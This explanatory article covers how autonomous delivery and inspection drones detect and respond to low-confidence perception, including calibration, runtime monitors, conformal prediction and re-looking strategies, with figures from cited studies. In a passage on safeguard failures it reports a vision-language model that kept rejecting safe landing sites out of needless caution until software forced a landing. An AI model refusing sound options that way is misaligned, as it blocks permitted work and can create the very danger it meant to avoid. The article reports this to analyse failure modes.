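# What an autonomous drone should do when its perception model reports low confidence: looking again, falling back to fixed rules, and validating both

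## What happens when a drone's perception model reports low confidence?

An autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft whose onboard software does most or all of the flying. Autonomous drones inspect power lines, survey fields and, increasingly, deliver parcels to homes. Without a pilot watching through the camera, the software has to work out from sensor data where the drone is, where the obstacles are, and whether the ground below is clear. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples, now do much of this work. A network used this way is called a perception model, and it turns sensor data into estimates such as "obstacle 20 m ahead" or "landing spot clear".

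Some perception errors come with a low-confidence flag, a signal that the model's current estimate is not good enough to act on. The flag may come from the model's own output or from a runtime monitor, a component that checks the model's inputs, internal state or outputs during flight and can reject them. The drone can then gather a better observation, or it can temporarily set the model aside and switch to a simple behaviour that engineers defined in advance. Which is better depends on why the flag was raised and what the drone can physically do in the meantime.

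Delivery firms are expanding while these questions are still open. According to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*, the US Federal Aviation Administration and National Transportation Safety Board are investigating the crash of an Amazon drone in Michigan, the cause of which is not yet known.

### From the camera to the motors

A drone usually turns sensor data into motion in four stages. Sensors record the surroundings, the perception model turns the recording into estimates, a planner uses those estimates to choose an action, and a flight controller adjusts the motors to carry it out. Arnez Yagualca (2025), in *Quantifying and Using Uncertainty in Deep Learning-based UAV Navigation*, describes a simpler version for a simulated drone that flies through a ring of gates. One network compresses each camera image into ten numbers. A second network,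 which acts as the planner, converts them into four commands (speed along three axes and rate of turn), and a low-level controller produces the motion.

The second network never receives the image, so if the ten numbers place the gate one metre to the left of its real position, the drone will fly into the frame even if that network works correctly. The perception model's uncertainty is also lost along the chain unless developers build the later stages to accept it as an input, which Arnez Yagualca calls challenging. A flag is cruder, a single yes-or-no signal that interrupts the chain before the planner acts.

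Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional safety monitors check the system's decisions and often assume the perception estimates are correct. Learned perception needs checks closer to the model. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use three such checks, any of which can raise the flag, for a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Before the model runs, one check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model is meant to work, and another compares the general look of the image with the training images. After the model runs, the third check examines values inside the network.

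The flag by itself does not change what the drone does, and Ferreira and colleagues note that most research on such monitors does not investigate what the vehicle should do after a flag.

A delivery drone may have to decide whether a customer's yard is clear for landing. The closest example in everyday service is probably Amazon's Prime Air. According to a description Amazon updated in November 2026, its drone hovers about 13 feet (4 m) above the ground and checks for people, pets, vehicles and other obstacles before releasing the package. It drops the package without landing, but its perception model has much the same task.

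*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) describes a decision process for a drone that carries defibrillators across a city and may have to make an emergency landing. A network proposes a landing zone and a monitor checks it. If the monitor confirms the zone, a decision module has the drone land. If the monitor rejects it, the module requests another attempt, or aborts the flight when another attempt would not be safe. Somebody has to decide beforehand when another attempt counts as safe.

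### What a confidence of 0.9 means

Suppose the perception model returns "clear" for the yard with a confidence of 0.9. Confidence is the number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to its output. Whether one may read it as "right nine times out of ten" is a matter of calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(output is correct | confidence = p) = p.

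If a person inspects 1,000 yards that the model labelled clear with 0.9 confidence, about 900 should be clear. If only 750 are, the model is overconfident.

Neural networks are often overconfident. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski et al., 2021) reports that deeper networks tend to put too much probability on their top-ranked answer. The confidence score usually comes from the softmax, a final step that rescales the network's raw scores to add up to one, as probabilities do. Guerin and colleagues warn that the only relevant information in a standard network's softmax output is which category scored highest.

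Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help the drone choose where to land. If 70% of yards are clear, a model that returns "clear, 0.7" for every yard is perfectly calibrated but useless for that decision. Flagging predictions below a confidence threshold only works if the model gives lower confidence to the cases it gets wrong. If it does, calibration helps with choosing the threshold.

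### Uncertainty from the picture and uncertainty from the training

For the drone above the yard, the cause of low confidence matters more than the score. Data uncertainty comes from the observation, through motion blur, glare, sensor noise, or too few pixels on a distant object, such as a garden hose barely visible from 30 m up. Model uncertainty comes from the limits of the network, mainly from training on few or no examples like the present one. A trampoline can cause it if none appeared in the training images.

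Gawlikowski and colleagues call model uncertainty reducible and data uncertainty irreducible because they are considering how to improve the model while its input data stay the same. Better training can teach a model to recognise objects it had not learned, such as trampolines, but it cannot bring back detail that a blurred picture has lost. The terms reducible and irreducible can confuse a drone operator because the options are reversed in flight. The drone can take another picture within seconds, but it has no realistic way of retraining its network before the battery runs down.

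In a small experiment, changing the list of object classes improved results far more than adding pictures did. *See&Say* (Ghazanfari and Wei, 2026) compared methods for judging whether a marked delivery pad is safe for a drop. One method ran an object detector and rejected the pad if any detected object overlapped it. It succeeded in 48.3% of cases with a list of ten object classes, ranging from pedestrians to buses and motorcycles, and in 91.6% with a list of everything present in the scenes. The paper's proposed method, which adds a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together), scored 95.8% with one frame and 97.5% with five consecutive frames.

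I would be a mistake to lean hard on these figures.

The data are 120 frames from three scenes in one suburban area, so the last gain would amount to about two frames. Consecutive video frames are also a weaker remedy than a deliberate change of viewpoint. In practice, no drone has a complete list, because nobody knows beforehand what will be lying in the yard. Still, taking more pictures with the ten-class list would have left the unlisted objects undetected.

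Ferreira and colleagues make a similar distinction. A backup sensor can help when a camera fails, and software that cleans up the image can help in fog. Neither helps when familiar things have unfamiliar attributes, such as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer encounters people in winter clothes. When an object fits none of the model's categories, they advise against relying on a better estimate to recover.

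The two sources of uncertainty overlap. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2020) argue in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* that heavy noise should also raise model uncertainty, even for an object that was common in training, so a cleaner picture can lower both. In the defibrillator study, the network clearly failed on a test image of a city at sunset, which differed from the training images in both altitude and light. A drone can change its altitude in seconds, but it would have to wait until morning for daylight.

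### Looking again, falling back, and why the aircraft cannot just stop

In re-observation, the drone looks once more because its perception model reported low confidence. It might descend a few metres and photograph the yard again, or move sideways until the glare is out of the picture. It might also switch on a sharper sensor that needs too much power or processing time to run continuously, an option Ferreira and colleagues mention.

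A fallback is a predefined behaviour that replaces the one the perception model was controlling. The defibrillator drone has four such emergency procedures, which cover many kinds of failure. It hovers when an external service is temporarily unavailable, and returns to base when communication is permanently lost but navigation still works. If it can no longer navigate but can still control its path, it makes an emergency landing. As a last resort, it stops the engines and opens a parachute.

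A drone that hovers after a low-confidence report may be re-observing or falling back, and its motors do the same thing in both cases. It is re-observing if it waits for a dog to leave and then checks again. It has fallen back if it hovers because its fixed rule for low confidence is "hold position".

A car can brake and stand still by default, though even that can be dangerous on a motorway. Aircraft have no equivalent. A multirotor, which holds itself up with several propellers, comes closest. In the *Hold Mode* of PX4, a common open-source autopilot, it hovers at its current position and altitude until the battery runs down. A fixed-wing aircraft circles in the same mode, because its wings lift only while air flows over them. PX4's *Hold Mode (Fixed-Wing)* also requires a position estimate, and an aircraft that loses the estimate in flight goes into a failsafe. If GPS is missing and the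 perception model supplies the position, circling depends on the same output that was just reported as low confidence.

Amazon's drone takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, so it must switch to vertical flight before it can hover.

A drone that responds to low confidence by landing still needs perception to land safely. In what Amazon calls a Safe Contingent Landing, the drone descends slowly while cameras and radar scan the ground for people, animals, obstacles and bad terrain, and it looks for another spot nearby if the first is not clear. Amazon lists triggers such as sudden wind, a cell tower outage or several failures in redundant systems, and in most of these cases the perception model may be working normally. When perception is the problem, the procedure depends on the component that is in doubt. Radar helps to the extent that it fails for different reasons than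 the cameras do.

Once its parachute is open, a drone can descend without perception, but it cannot control where it lands. The defibrillator drone weighs up to 7 kg and flies at about 120 m. If it fell from that height with nothing to slow it, it would hit the ground at 48.5 m/s. A parachute makes a direct hit on a person much less severe. However, the drone could still land on a busy road and cause a traffic accident with several deaths, which is the worst outcome in the analysis by Guerin and colleagues.

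### Three ways for the safeguard to fail

The perception model may be wrong without reporting low confidence, or report low confidence when it is right. The drone's response to a low-confidence report may also be unsafe.

*Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) has examples of each. In 20 emergency-landing scenarios, a vision-language model approved or rejected candidate sites, so its yes or no served as the flag. Fifteen runs ended safely, all on open rooftops. In two runs the drone landed on a highway, once with a vehicle already there, and in two more the model approved rooftops full of ventilation equipment. In the remaining run it kept rejecting safe sites, at one point because it mistook some pipes for birds that should not be disturbed. After ten rounds the software reached its limit and forced a landing. Twenty runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the forced landing shows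 how needless caution can lead to an unsafe response.

Outside an experiment, it is often harder to tell which failure occurred. *Amazon Delivery Drone Drops Package Directly Into Customer's Swimming Pool* (Landymore, 2026) describes a drop into the middle of the water. The outcome alone is not enough to tell whether the perception model was wrong with high confidence or something else was at fault, such as the choice of delivery point.

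*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced standard measures for the first two failures. Residual hazard is the share of all cases in which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output. Availability cost is the share of all cases in which the model is right and the monitor rejects its output. A stricter monitor usually lowers residual hazard and raises availability cost.

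Neither measure accounts for what the drone does after the monitor rejects an output. Suppose the perception model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 landing checks. A lenient monitor catches 40 of the errors but also rejects 95 correct outputs, while a strict one catches 48 errors and rejects 300 correct outputs. Suppose also that one in twenty of the drone's responses to a rejection is dangerous, because the drone ends up in the road or runs out of battery while it looks for another spot.

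| Per 1,000 landing checks | Lenient monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Residual hazard | 10 (1%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Availability cost | 95 (9.5%) | 300 (30%) |
| Flags that need a response | 135 | 348 |
| Dangerous responses | about 7 | about 17 |
| Missed errors plus dangerous responses | about 17 | about 19 |

If a missed error and a dangerous response count equally, the drone is slightly worse off with the strict monitor, even though that monitor misses far fewer errors. If the response goes wrong only once in a hundred times, the strict monitor is much better, with a combined total of about 5 missed errors and dangerous responses, compared with 11 for the other monitor.

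## How does the system know that its perception may be wrong?

A drone in flight cannot compare its perception model's answer with the truth, so the low-confidence flag has to rest on indirect evidence. The system can examine the scores behind the answer, or disturb the network slightly and measure how much the answer changes. It can compare current flight conditions and images with those the model was built for. If the camera sees something of known size and shape, such as a runway, the system can also check the answer against the object's geometry.

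### Softmax scores

The softmax score costs nothing extra, because a classification network computes it anyway. Suppose the network sorts yards into "clear" and "blocked". Its last layer produces a raw score v for each label, and softmax converts these into confidences:

p_i = e^(v_i) / Σ_j e^(v_j)

Raw scores of 3.0 for "clear" and 0.8 for "blocked" give "clear" a confidence of 0.90. If the developers set the threshold at 0.95, the system flags this result as low confidence.

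With two labels, the result depends only on the difference between the raw scores. Scores of −5.0 and −7.2 also give 0.90, even though both are so low that the picture may resemble neither kind of yard. The formula divides a total of one among its labels, and it has no label for a picture that fits neither.

Object detectors, which draw boxes around things in a picture, give each box a similar score, the probability that it contains any object multiplied by the probability of the object's label. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that this product often overstates or understates the real uncertainty.

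Developers can correct some of this after training. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) recommend analysing calibration carefully every time. They note that researchers found neural networks fairly well calibrated in 2005 but badly calibrated by 2017, after networks had grown and training techniques had changed. They describe one remedy, Platt scaling, which rescales the scores with a simple formula fitted to labelled images kept out of training. In a two-label problem, this brings the accuracy of labels scored 0.9 closer to nine in ten, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so a blocked yard that scored higher than most clear ones will still do so.

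### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Their outputs tend to match on familiar pictures, because training has pushed them all towards the same labels, but nothing in training has forced them to match on unfamiliar ones. Five networks might give "clear" probabilities of 0.93, 0.91, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90 for a plain lawn, and 0.98, 0.35, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.97 for a lawn with a trampoline. The trampoline probabilities still average 0.75, but their standard deviation is about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the plain lawn. The drone can use this spread to flag that its perception may be wrong.

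Training and running five networks is expensive. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network by switching off random parts of it and running the same picture through it T times. The model uncertainty is the variance of the T outputs:

σ²_model = (1/T) Σ_t (y_t − ȳ)²

Loquercio and colleagues explain that this should work because a large network stores what it has seen often in several redundant ways, so losing a few parts hardly changes its answer. It lacks this redundancy for rare sights, so its answer varies much more. They used 20 passes per picture, which allowed about ten results a second. That is plenty for a hovering drone, but a drone flying at 10 m/s covers a metre between results.

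The spread between passes says little about a noisy camera, since every pass receives the same noisy picture. Loquercio and colleagues therefore also carry the camera's known noise through the network as a variance v, and add the two parts:

σ²_total = (1/T) Σ_t [ v_t + (μ_t − μ̄)² ]

Here μ_t is the output of pass t and μ̄ is the average over all passes. The method works on already trained networks, which matters to a firm that buys its perception model.

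They also used the uncertainty estimate as a switch. In a simulation, a network corrected a quadrotor's flight model for effects such as air drag, and the software went back to the plain physics model whenever the network's uncertainty exceeded five times the average on test data. Compared with always using the correction, this reduced the tracking error by 8% on a figure-eight course and by 2% on a circle. The gain is small, and the network was correcting flight dynamics rather than interpreting images, but the system has both an uncertainty flag and a simple fallback. *Quantifying and Using Uncertainty in Deep Learning-based UAV Navigation* proposes a more extensive design, with dropout in the gate-racing drone's perception network followed by an ensemble of control networks that output the velocity commands, but does not yet give any flight results.

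Agreement between networks is weak evidence that they are right when they were all trained on the same pictures. If the people who labelled those pictures marked every covered swimming pool as flat ground, five networks will make the same mistake, and so will 20 passes through one of them.

### A predicted variance

A network that estimates a number, such as the height above ground or the position of a runway corner in the picture, can have a second output for its own likely error. During training, the developers score each estimate μ and its predicted standard deviation σ against the true value y with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

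L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Training makes L as small as possible. Suppose an estimate is off by 2 pixels. If the predicted σ is 0.5, the loss is 7.3, because the first term is large when the error is four times σ. If σ is 10, the loss is 2.3, because the second term grows with σ. The loss is lowest, at 1.2, when σ is 2, equal to the error. The error on a new picture can't be measured when the network makes its estimate, so the network learns to predict a larger σ for the kinds of picture that tend to have large errors, such as blurred pictures or those of distant objects.

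Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks this way to find the four corners of a runway. Their preferred design had an average error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. One network they examined more closely typically predicted a standard deviation of about 1 pixel, and its predictions were close to calibrated but slightly overconfident. For safety-critical use, they suggest widening each standard deviation by about 20%. Their networks needed one pass per picture and handled 30 to 60 pictures a second on a consumer laptop.

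Anyone copying the method should use the formula above, because the preprint's version lacks the ½ before the logarithm. Minimising that version would give variances half as large as they should be.

The predicted σ has the same weakness as the predicted corner positions, because both come from the same network and the same training pictures. Cima and colleagues point out that σ is only meaningful for inputs that resemble the training data. A network trained on summer pictures may misplace the corners of a snow-covered runway and also misestimate the size of that error.

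### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the model alone and measures its errors on fresh, labelled data. For the yard, the developers might collect n = 999 pictures that played no part in training, the calibration set. For each picture they compute a nonconformity score, which is high when the model did badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. They then choose a tolerated miss rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position

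k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.05, k is 950. Say the 950th score is 0.7. For every new yard, the drone keeps each label whose score would be at most 0.7, which means each label with a probability of at least 0.3. A yard with "clear, 0.9" keeps only "clear". A yard with "clear, 0.6" and "blocked, 0.4" keeps both labels, and the drone can treat that as its flag.

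The method comes with a guarantee:

P(the correct label is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α

If the new yard is the same sort of yard as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 950th. This is true however good or bad the network is, but a poor network keeps both labels more often.

The guarantee covers all yards together, so the error rate can be higher among the yards where the drone acts. Suppose that in 1,000 new yards the drone drops the correct label 50 times, as α allows, and keeps both labels for 600. Those 600 include the correct label, so all 50 errors fall among the 400 yards with a single label. The drone acts only on those 400 and would be wrong in 12.5% of them.

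Zouzou and colleagues apply the method to the box that a detector draws around a runway. The next stage of their landing system crops the image to this box and looks for the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off part of the runway can ruin the position estimate. They measure how far each side of the predicted box falls short of the true one and move the sides outwards accordingly. Because any of the four sides can fall short, they divide α by four. For an overall miss rate of 10%, each side is allowed 2.5%, and with 999 calibration boxes the margin for each side is the 975th smallest error. A very large box would always contain the runway but would blur the corners in the next stage, so the paper proposes a metric that scores both whether the box contains the runway and how small it is.

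The simplest version of this margin is the same number of pixels in every picture, and a second version scales with the size of the box. Neither grows when a picture is difficult, so they give the aircraft a safety margin but don't flag that its perception may be wrong. Developers who want that flag need a score that responds to the difficulty of each picture.

All of this assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that nobody could pick out the new cases if they were shuffled in among the calibration cases. Photos of yards taken from May to September are not exchangeable with photos taken in January, so the guarantee no longer holds once the first snow falls, and nothing in the output shows this. Some variants tolerate certain changes in the data, as Zouzou and colleagues note, but a developer still has to know what kind of change to prepare for.

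### ODD, out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitors

The methods so far all use something the model has computed. Dario and colleagues put such monitors in one category and add two categories for monitors that work before the model runs.

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the flight is within written limits. For the runway detector, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4° of the centreline as seen from the runway, and banked no more than 10°, with further limits on its descent path, pitch and heading. Because the monitor consists of explicit rules, engineers can verify it like other aviation software. However, it needs information from sensors other than the camera, and it can only check limits that somebody has thought of and can measure. The runway detector's ODD also excludes fog and rain, but the monitor in the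 experiment could not check for them because the dataset has no weather records.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares each picture with the training pictures. Dario and colleagues used four properties: brightness, colour saturation, the number of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. They recorded the usual range of each property in training and rejected any picture that fell in the extreme tail for at least one property.

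Such a summary is necessary because a colour picture of only 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and statistical tests for unusual data work badly with that many. Cima and colleagues explain that a picture with unusual brightness is certainly unusual, but that one with normal brightness may still be unusual in many other ways. A trampoline on a sunny lawn would probably pass all four tests. They also caution against adjusting the input to fit the range, because a dark picture that software has brightened to the right average may still lack detail that a daylight picture would contain.

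An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs that the model is failing on the current image. It may use confidence scores, ensembles, conformal prediction or values inside the network. The version in the experiment recorded the raw scores behind every correct detection in training, grouped them and drew boundaries around each group. In flight, it rejects any detection whose raw scores lie outside all the boundaries.

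Many researchers also call this last kind of monitor "out-of-distribution". Dario and colleagues object that an odd value inside the network may come from a strange picture or from a mistake on an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish between the two. They want developers to judge these monitors only by whether they catch errors.

### The runway-detection experiment

Dario and colleagues measured three quantities, each as a share of all test pictures: residual hazard (wrong outputs that the monitor accepts), availability cost (correct outputs that it rejects) and safety gain (wrong outputs that it rejects). Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, since the monitor either rejects or accepts each wrong output.

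Dario and colleagues trained a small, fast detector on synthetic runway pictures from Google Earth Studio. They tested it on 2,212 other pictures, showing 79 runways it had not seen. They counted the model as wrong on a picture if it missed the runway or drew a false box. A box also counted as false if the area it shared with the true box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

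| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105 by rejecting 41% of the pictures. The model had got about three-quarters of the rejected pictures right. Rejecting the same share at random would have cut the residual hazard to about 0.120. The model was still wrong on more than one in six of the pictures that the monitors accepted.

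The monitors' combined safety gain comes close to the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues emphasise as a sign that the monitors complement each other, but monitors that rejected pictures at random would show much the same pattern. Of the three, only the OMS monitor clearly picks out errors. About 38% of the pictures it rejected were errors, compared with 20% of all pictures. The ODD and OOD monitors are meant to stop the model from working where nobody has established how well it works, so they shouldn't be expected to find every error. All three were also deliberately simple versions. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use.

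In a second experiment the same pictures were spoiled in five ways: too much brightness, defocus, a frosted-glass effect, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor had nothing to detect. Some of the results:

| Corruption | Model's error rate | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | OMS: residual hazard | OMS: availability cost |
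|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strong | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Defocus, medium | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 0.327 | 0.116 |
| Frosted glass, medium | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Noise, strong | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

In the defocus and noise rows, the OOD monitor achieved a residual hazard of zero by rejecting every picture. That may be acceptable, as the paper argues, because such conditions are rare, and with strong noise the model was wrong four times out of five anyway. In strong fog, however, the model was right on 71% of the pictures, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too.

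The frosted-glass row is more worrying because the model's error rate nearly doubled compared with the clean pictures, yet the OOD monitor still rejected 19% of the pictures. Apparently this blur did not push the four properties far enough out of their usual range.

With strong noise, the OMS monitor did worse than chance. The model had been right on 64% of the pictures the monitor rejected, but on only 18% of pictures overall. This is probably because the monitor examines the scores behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway completely and the model detects nothing. The same gap would matter a great deal above a yard, where a detector indicates "clear" by reporting no objects.

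### A check borrowed from satellite navigation

GPS receivers have a similar problem, since a faulty satellite can send a signal that looks normal. A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the error of its clock. If it receives signals from six, it can test whether they are all consistent with one position. Navigation engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway pictures, where the four corners also give more measurements than the calculation needs.

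The network first predicts where each corner lies in the picture, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. Software then searches for the pose, meaning the aircraft's position and orientation, that best explains the four points, and gives uncertain points less weight. From that pose and the runway's surveyed dimensions, it calculates where the corners should appear in the picture. The differences Δx and Δy between the predicted and the calculated corners are the residuals. The software divides each by its standard deviation, squares it and adds up the results:

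S = Σ_k [ (Δx_k / σ_x,k)² + (Δy_k / σ_y,k)² ]

Four corners with two coordinates each make eight measurements. The pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. If the network's errors follow the Gaussian distributions it predicted, S follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which the chance of exceeding a value t is

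P(S > t) = e^(−t/2)

A threshold of −2 ln(0.001), or about 13.8, accepts 99.9% of sound predictions. An S of 5 is unremarkable, because 8% of sound predictions would score at least that high. Only about three in ten million would score 30 or higher, so the aircraft should reject a prediction with an S of 30.

The pseudocode in the preprint appears to reverse this comparison. It rejects a prediction when the chi-square density is high, but with two degrees of freedom the density is highest for the smallest residuals, so it would discard the best fits. The paper's text describes the test correctly, with an alert when S exceeds the threshold.

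In one of their examples, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No pose fits two correct near corners and two far corners with that much error, so the residuals were large. When Valentin and colleagues applied the same 184 m error to all their validation pictures, the values of S were clearly separate from the normal ones. The result is convincing for that one kind of fault.

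At 30 pictures a second, a false alarm in one picture out of 1,000 comes to about one every 33 seconds. The aircraft could wait for two rejected pictures in a row before reacting, which would help a lot if errors in successive pictures were independent. Cima and colleagues caution that they may not be, because in conditions with little training data, a large error in one picture makes another in the next more likely.

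The check also depends on how well the predicted standard deviations are calibrated. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, S grows by a factor of 1.44, and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold rises from 0.1% to about 0.8%. Valentin and colleagues suggest a correction of roughly this size for their own network. If the predicted standard deviations are too large, there are fewer false alarms, but more real faults pass the check.

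Even with perfect calibration, the check misses any error that fits the runway's geometry. The four corners have eight coordinates, which can be wrong in eight independent ways. For small errors, six of these look like a change of pose, so the fit adjusts the pose to match them, and only the other two leave a residual. If all four corners shift 5 pixels to the right, they land almost exactly where they would if the camera had turned slightly, so the estimated pose will include that turn. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that when the corner errors are perfectly correlated, the residual can be zero despite the fault.

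A larger example would be an airport with two parallel runways of the same size. If the network finds the corners of the wrong runway, they fit perfectly, and the calculated position is off by the distance between the runways. To notice this error, the aircraft needs a position from another source, such as GPS. Extra points on the runway would not help here, although they do help against other faults, since eight points instead of four would give ten degrees of freedom instead of two.

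A delivery drone could use the same check on a landing pad with four corners and a known size. The check would confirm where the pad is, but it would not detect a dog lying on it. It also would not work in an ordinary yard, which has no surveyed dimensions to compare with.

### Confident errors

Suppose the yard contains a pond covered in duckweed, and the perception model classifies it as lawn. None of the checks catches the mistake. The ODD monitor accepts the flight because the weather and height are within limits. The OOD monitor accepts the picture because it is about as bright, green and textured as the lawns in the training set. The model returns "clear, 0.98", and the rest of the ensemble agrees because it learned from the same pictures that flat and green means grass. The conformal method keeps only the label "clear", and the values inside the network are similar to those for real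 lawns.

Dario and colleagues call such cases in-distribution errors and say it is rarely possible to find out why they happen. One known cause is an adversarial attack, in which somebody alters the input too slightly for people to notice but enough to mislead the network. In their test on 2,212 clean runway pictures, about 230 (10.5%) led to errors that passed all three monitors.

A stricter confidence threshold does not solve the problem. If the drone questions every prediction below 0.95, it will still accept a pond that its model labels as a lawn with 0.98 confidence. The drone looks again or falls back to fixed rules only after a prediction is flagged, so here it will do neither and will land in the water. A threshold above 0.98 would flag the pond, but it would also flag a large share of the real lawns.

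## How does looking again work, and when does it help?

A second look helps when its errors have different causes from those of the first. If a drone photographs a yard twice from the same spot, a tenth of a second apart, its perception model will usually make the same mistakes on both pictures. If the drone instead moves ten metres to the side before the second picture, glare falls elsewhere and a tree hides a different patch of lawn, so the model is less likely to repeat a mistake. However, moving uses time and battery charge.

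### What a second reading is worth

Suppose the drone is about to land, and records from similar yards put the chance that a person is below at 0.2. The perception model gives one of two readings, "clear" or "blocked". If a person is there, it wrongly returns "clear" with a probability of 0.1. If nobody is there, it returns "clear" with a probability of 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the chance that a person is below after one "clear" reading:

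(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

A second "clear" reading lowers it to 0.3%, provided the readings are independent, meaning that a mistake in the first doesn't make a mistake in the second more likely:

(0.2 × 0.1²) / (0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9²) = 0.002 / 0.65 ≈ 0.3%

Successive video frames are rarely independent. If the model missed a person because she was lying in deep shade, she will still be in deep shade in the next frame. In the extreme case, every later frame repeats the first reading, and the chance that a person is present stays at 2.7% however many frames the drone collects. Software that multiplied the probabilities as if the frames were independent would report 0.3% after two frames, about a ninth of the true risk. Most real frames fall between these two cases. If the second frame repeats the first reading half the time and is independent the other half,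 the chance that a person is present after two "clear" readings is 1.6%.

A "blocked" reading counts just as much in the other direction. One independent reading of each kind puts the chance back at 20%.

### Another frame from the same place

Taking another frame takes a fraction of a second. It helps when the cause of the low-confidence flag goes away by itself, such as motion blur from a gust or a bird crossing the picture. Waiting does not help if the cause is specific to the location.

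Zhang and Jiao (2026), in *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, simulated two kinds of camera outage on a quadrotor that navigates by cameras and motion sensors, without GPS. The cameras went dark either for eight seconds or along a 1.35 m stretch of the route. When the picture disappears, the drone cannot tell which kind of outage it is in. A drone that hovered and waited completed 93 of 96 flights with timed outages, but none of 96 with position-dependent outages, because it had stopped inside the dark stretch. Thirteen of the 96 position-dependent flights ended in a hard failure, a category that includes drifting more than 2 m from the commanded position. The experiment doesn't show how to detect a misleading picture, which is harder to recognise than a missing one, but in both cases the drone needs to know whether the cause will pass.

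In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a ground vehicle keep looking until the vision-language model that plans its moves was confident enough. Before the model plans, software uses conformal prediction to turn the model's confidence into a score. If the score is below 0.7, the vehicle turns its camera, switches to another camera, or waits briefly and takes a new picture. On 50 real driving scenes from a ground robot and a public dataset, looking again raised the average score from 0.842 to 0.936.

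That rise is weak evidence. The loop discards every picture that scores below 0.7, so the average would go up even if the new pictures were no better and the scores merely fluctuated. A second test, in simulation, is more useful because it also measured how often the model classified objects correctly.

| Threshold | Extra looks, on average | Objects classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 63% |
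| 0.7 | 1.2 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 95% |

Here stricter thresholds did coincide with better perception. But the exact figures all match fractions with a denominator of 17 or 19, so the sample was probably tiny.

The paper's headline results, up to 40% less variability and up to 5% more success, come from comparing two versions of the model that Bhatt and colleagues had fine-tuned, or trained further for the task, on differently selected data. Both versions used re-observation, so the comparison doesn't measure its effect. Re-observation alone raised the average score for the vehicle's plans only slightly, from 0.279 to 0.306, and fine-tuning then raised it to 0.955.

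The loop would be easy to adapt to a drone, since it needs only a score, a threshold and a way to get another picture. Waiting would have more drawbacks, though, because a hovering drone keeps using power while the wind pushes it around. The loop as Bhatt and colleagues describe it also has no limit on the number of looks, and a drone would need one.

### Stopping at the first confident frame

Stopping at the first confident frame gives the model several chances to make the same dangerous mistake. Suppose the drone above the yard takes up to five independent looks and lands as soon as one returns "clear". If a person is below, the chance of at least one false "clear" is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The table compares this rule with two others for 1,000 yards, 200 of which have a person below.

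| Rule | Landings in empty yards | Landings on a person | Share of landings on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, land if "clear" | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Up to five looks, land at the first "clear" | 800 | 82 | 9.3% |
| Two looks, land only if both are "clear" | 648 | 2 | 0.3% |

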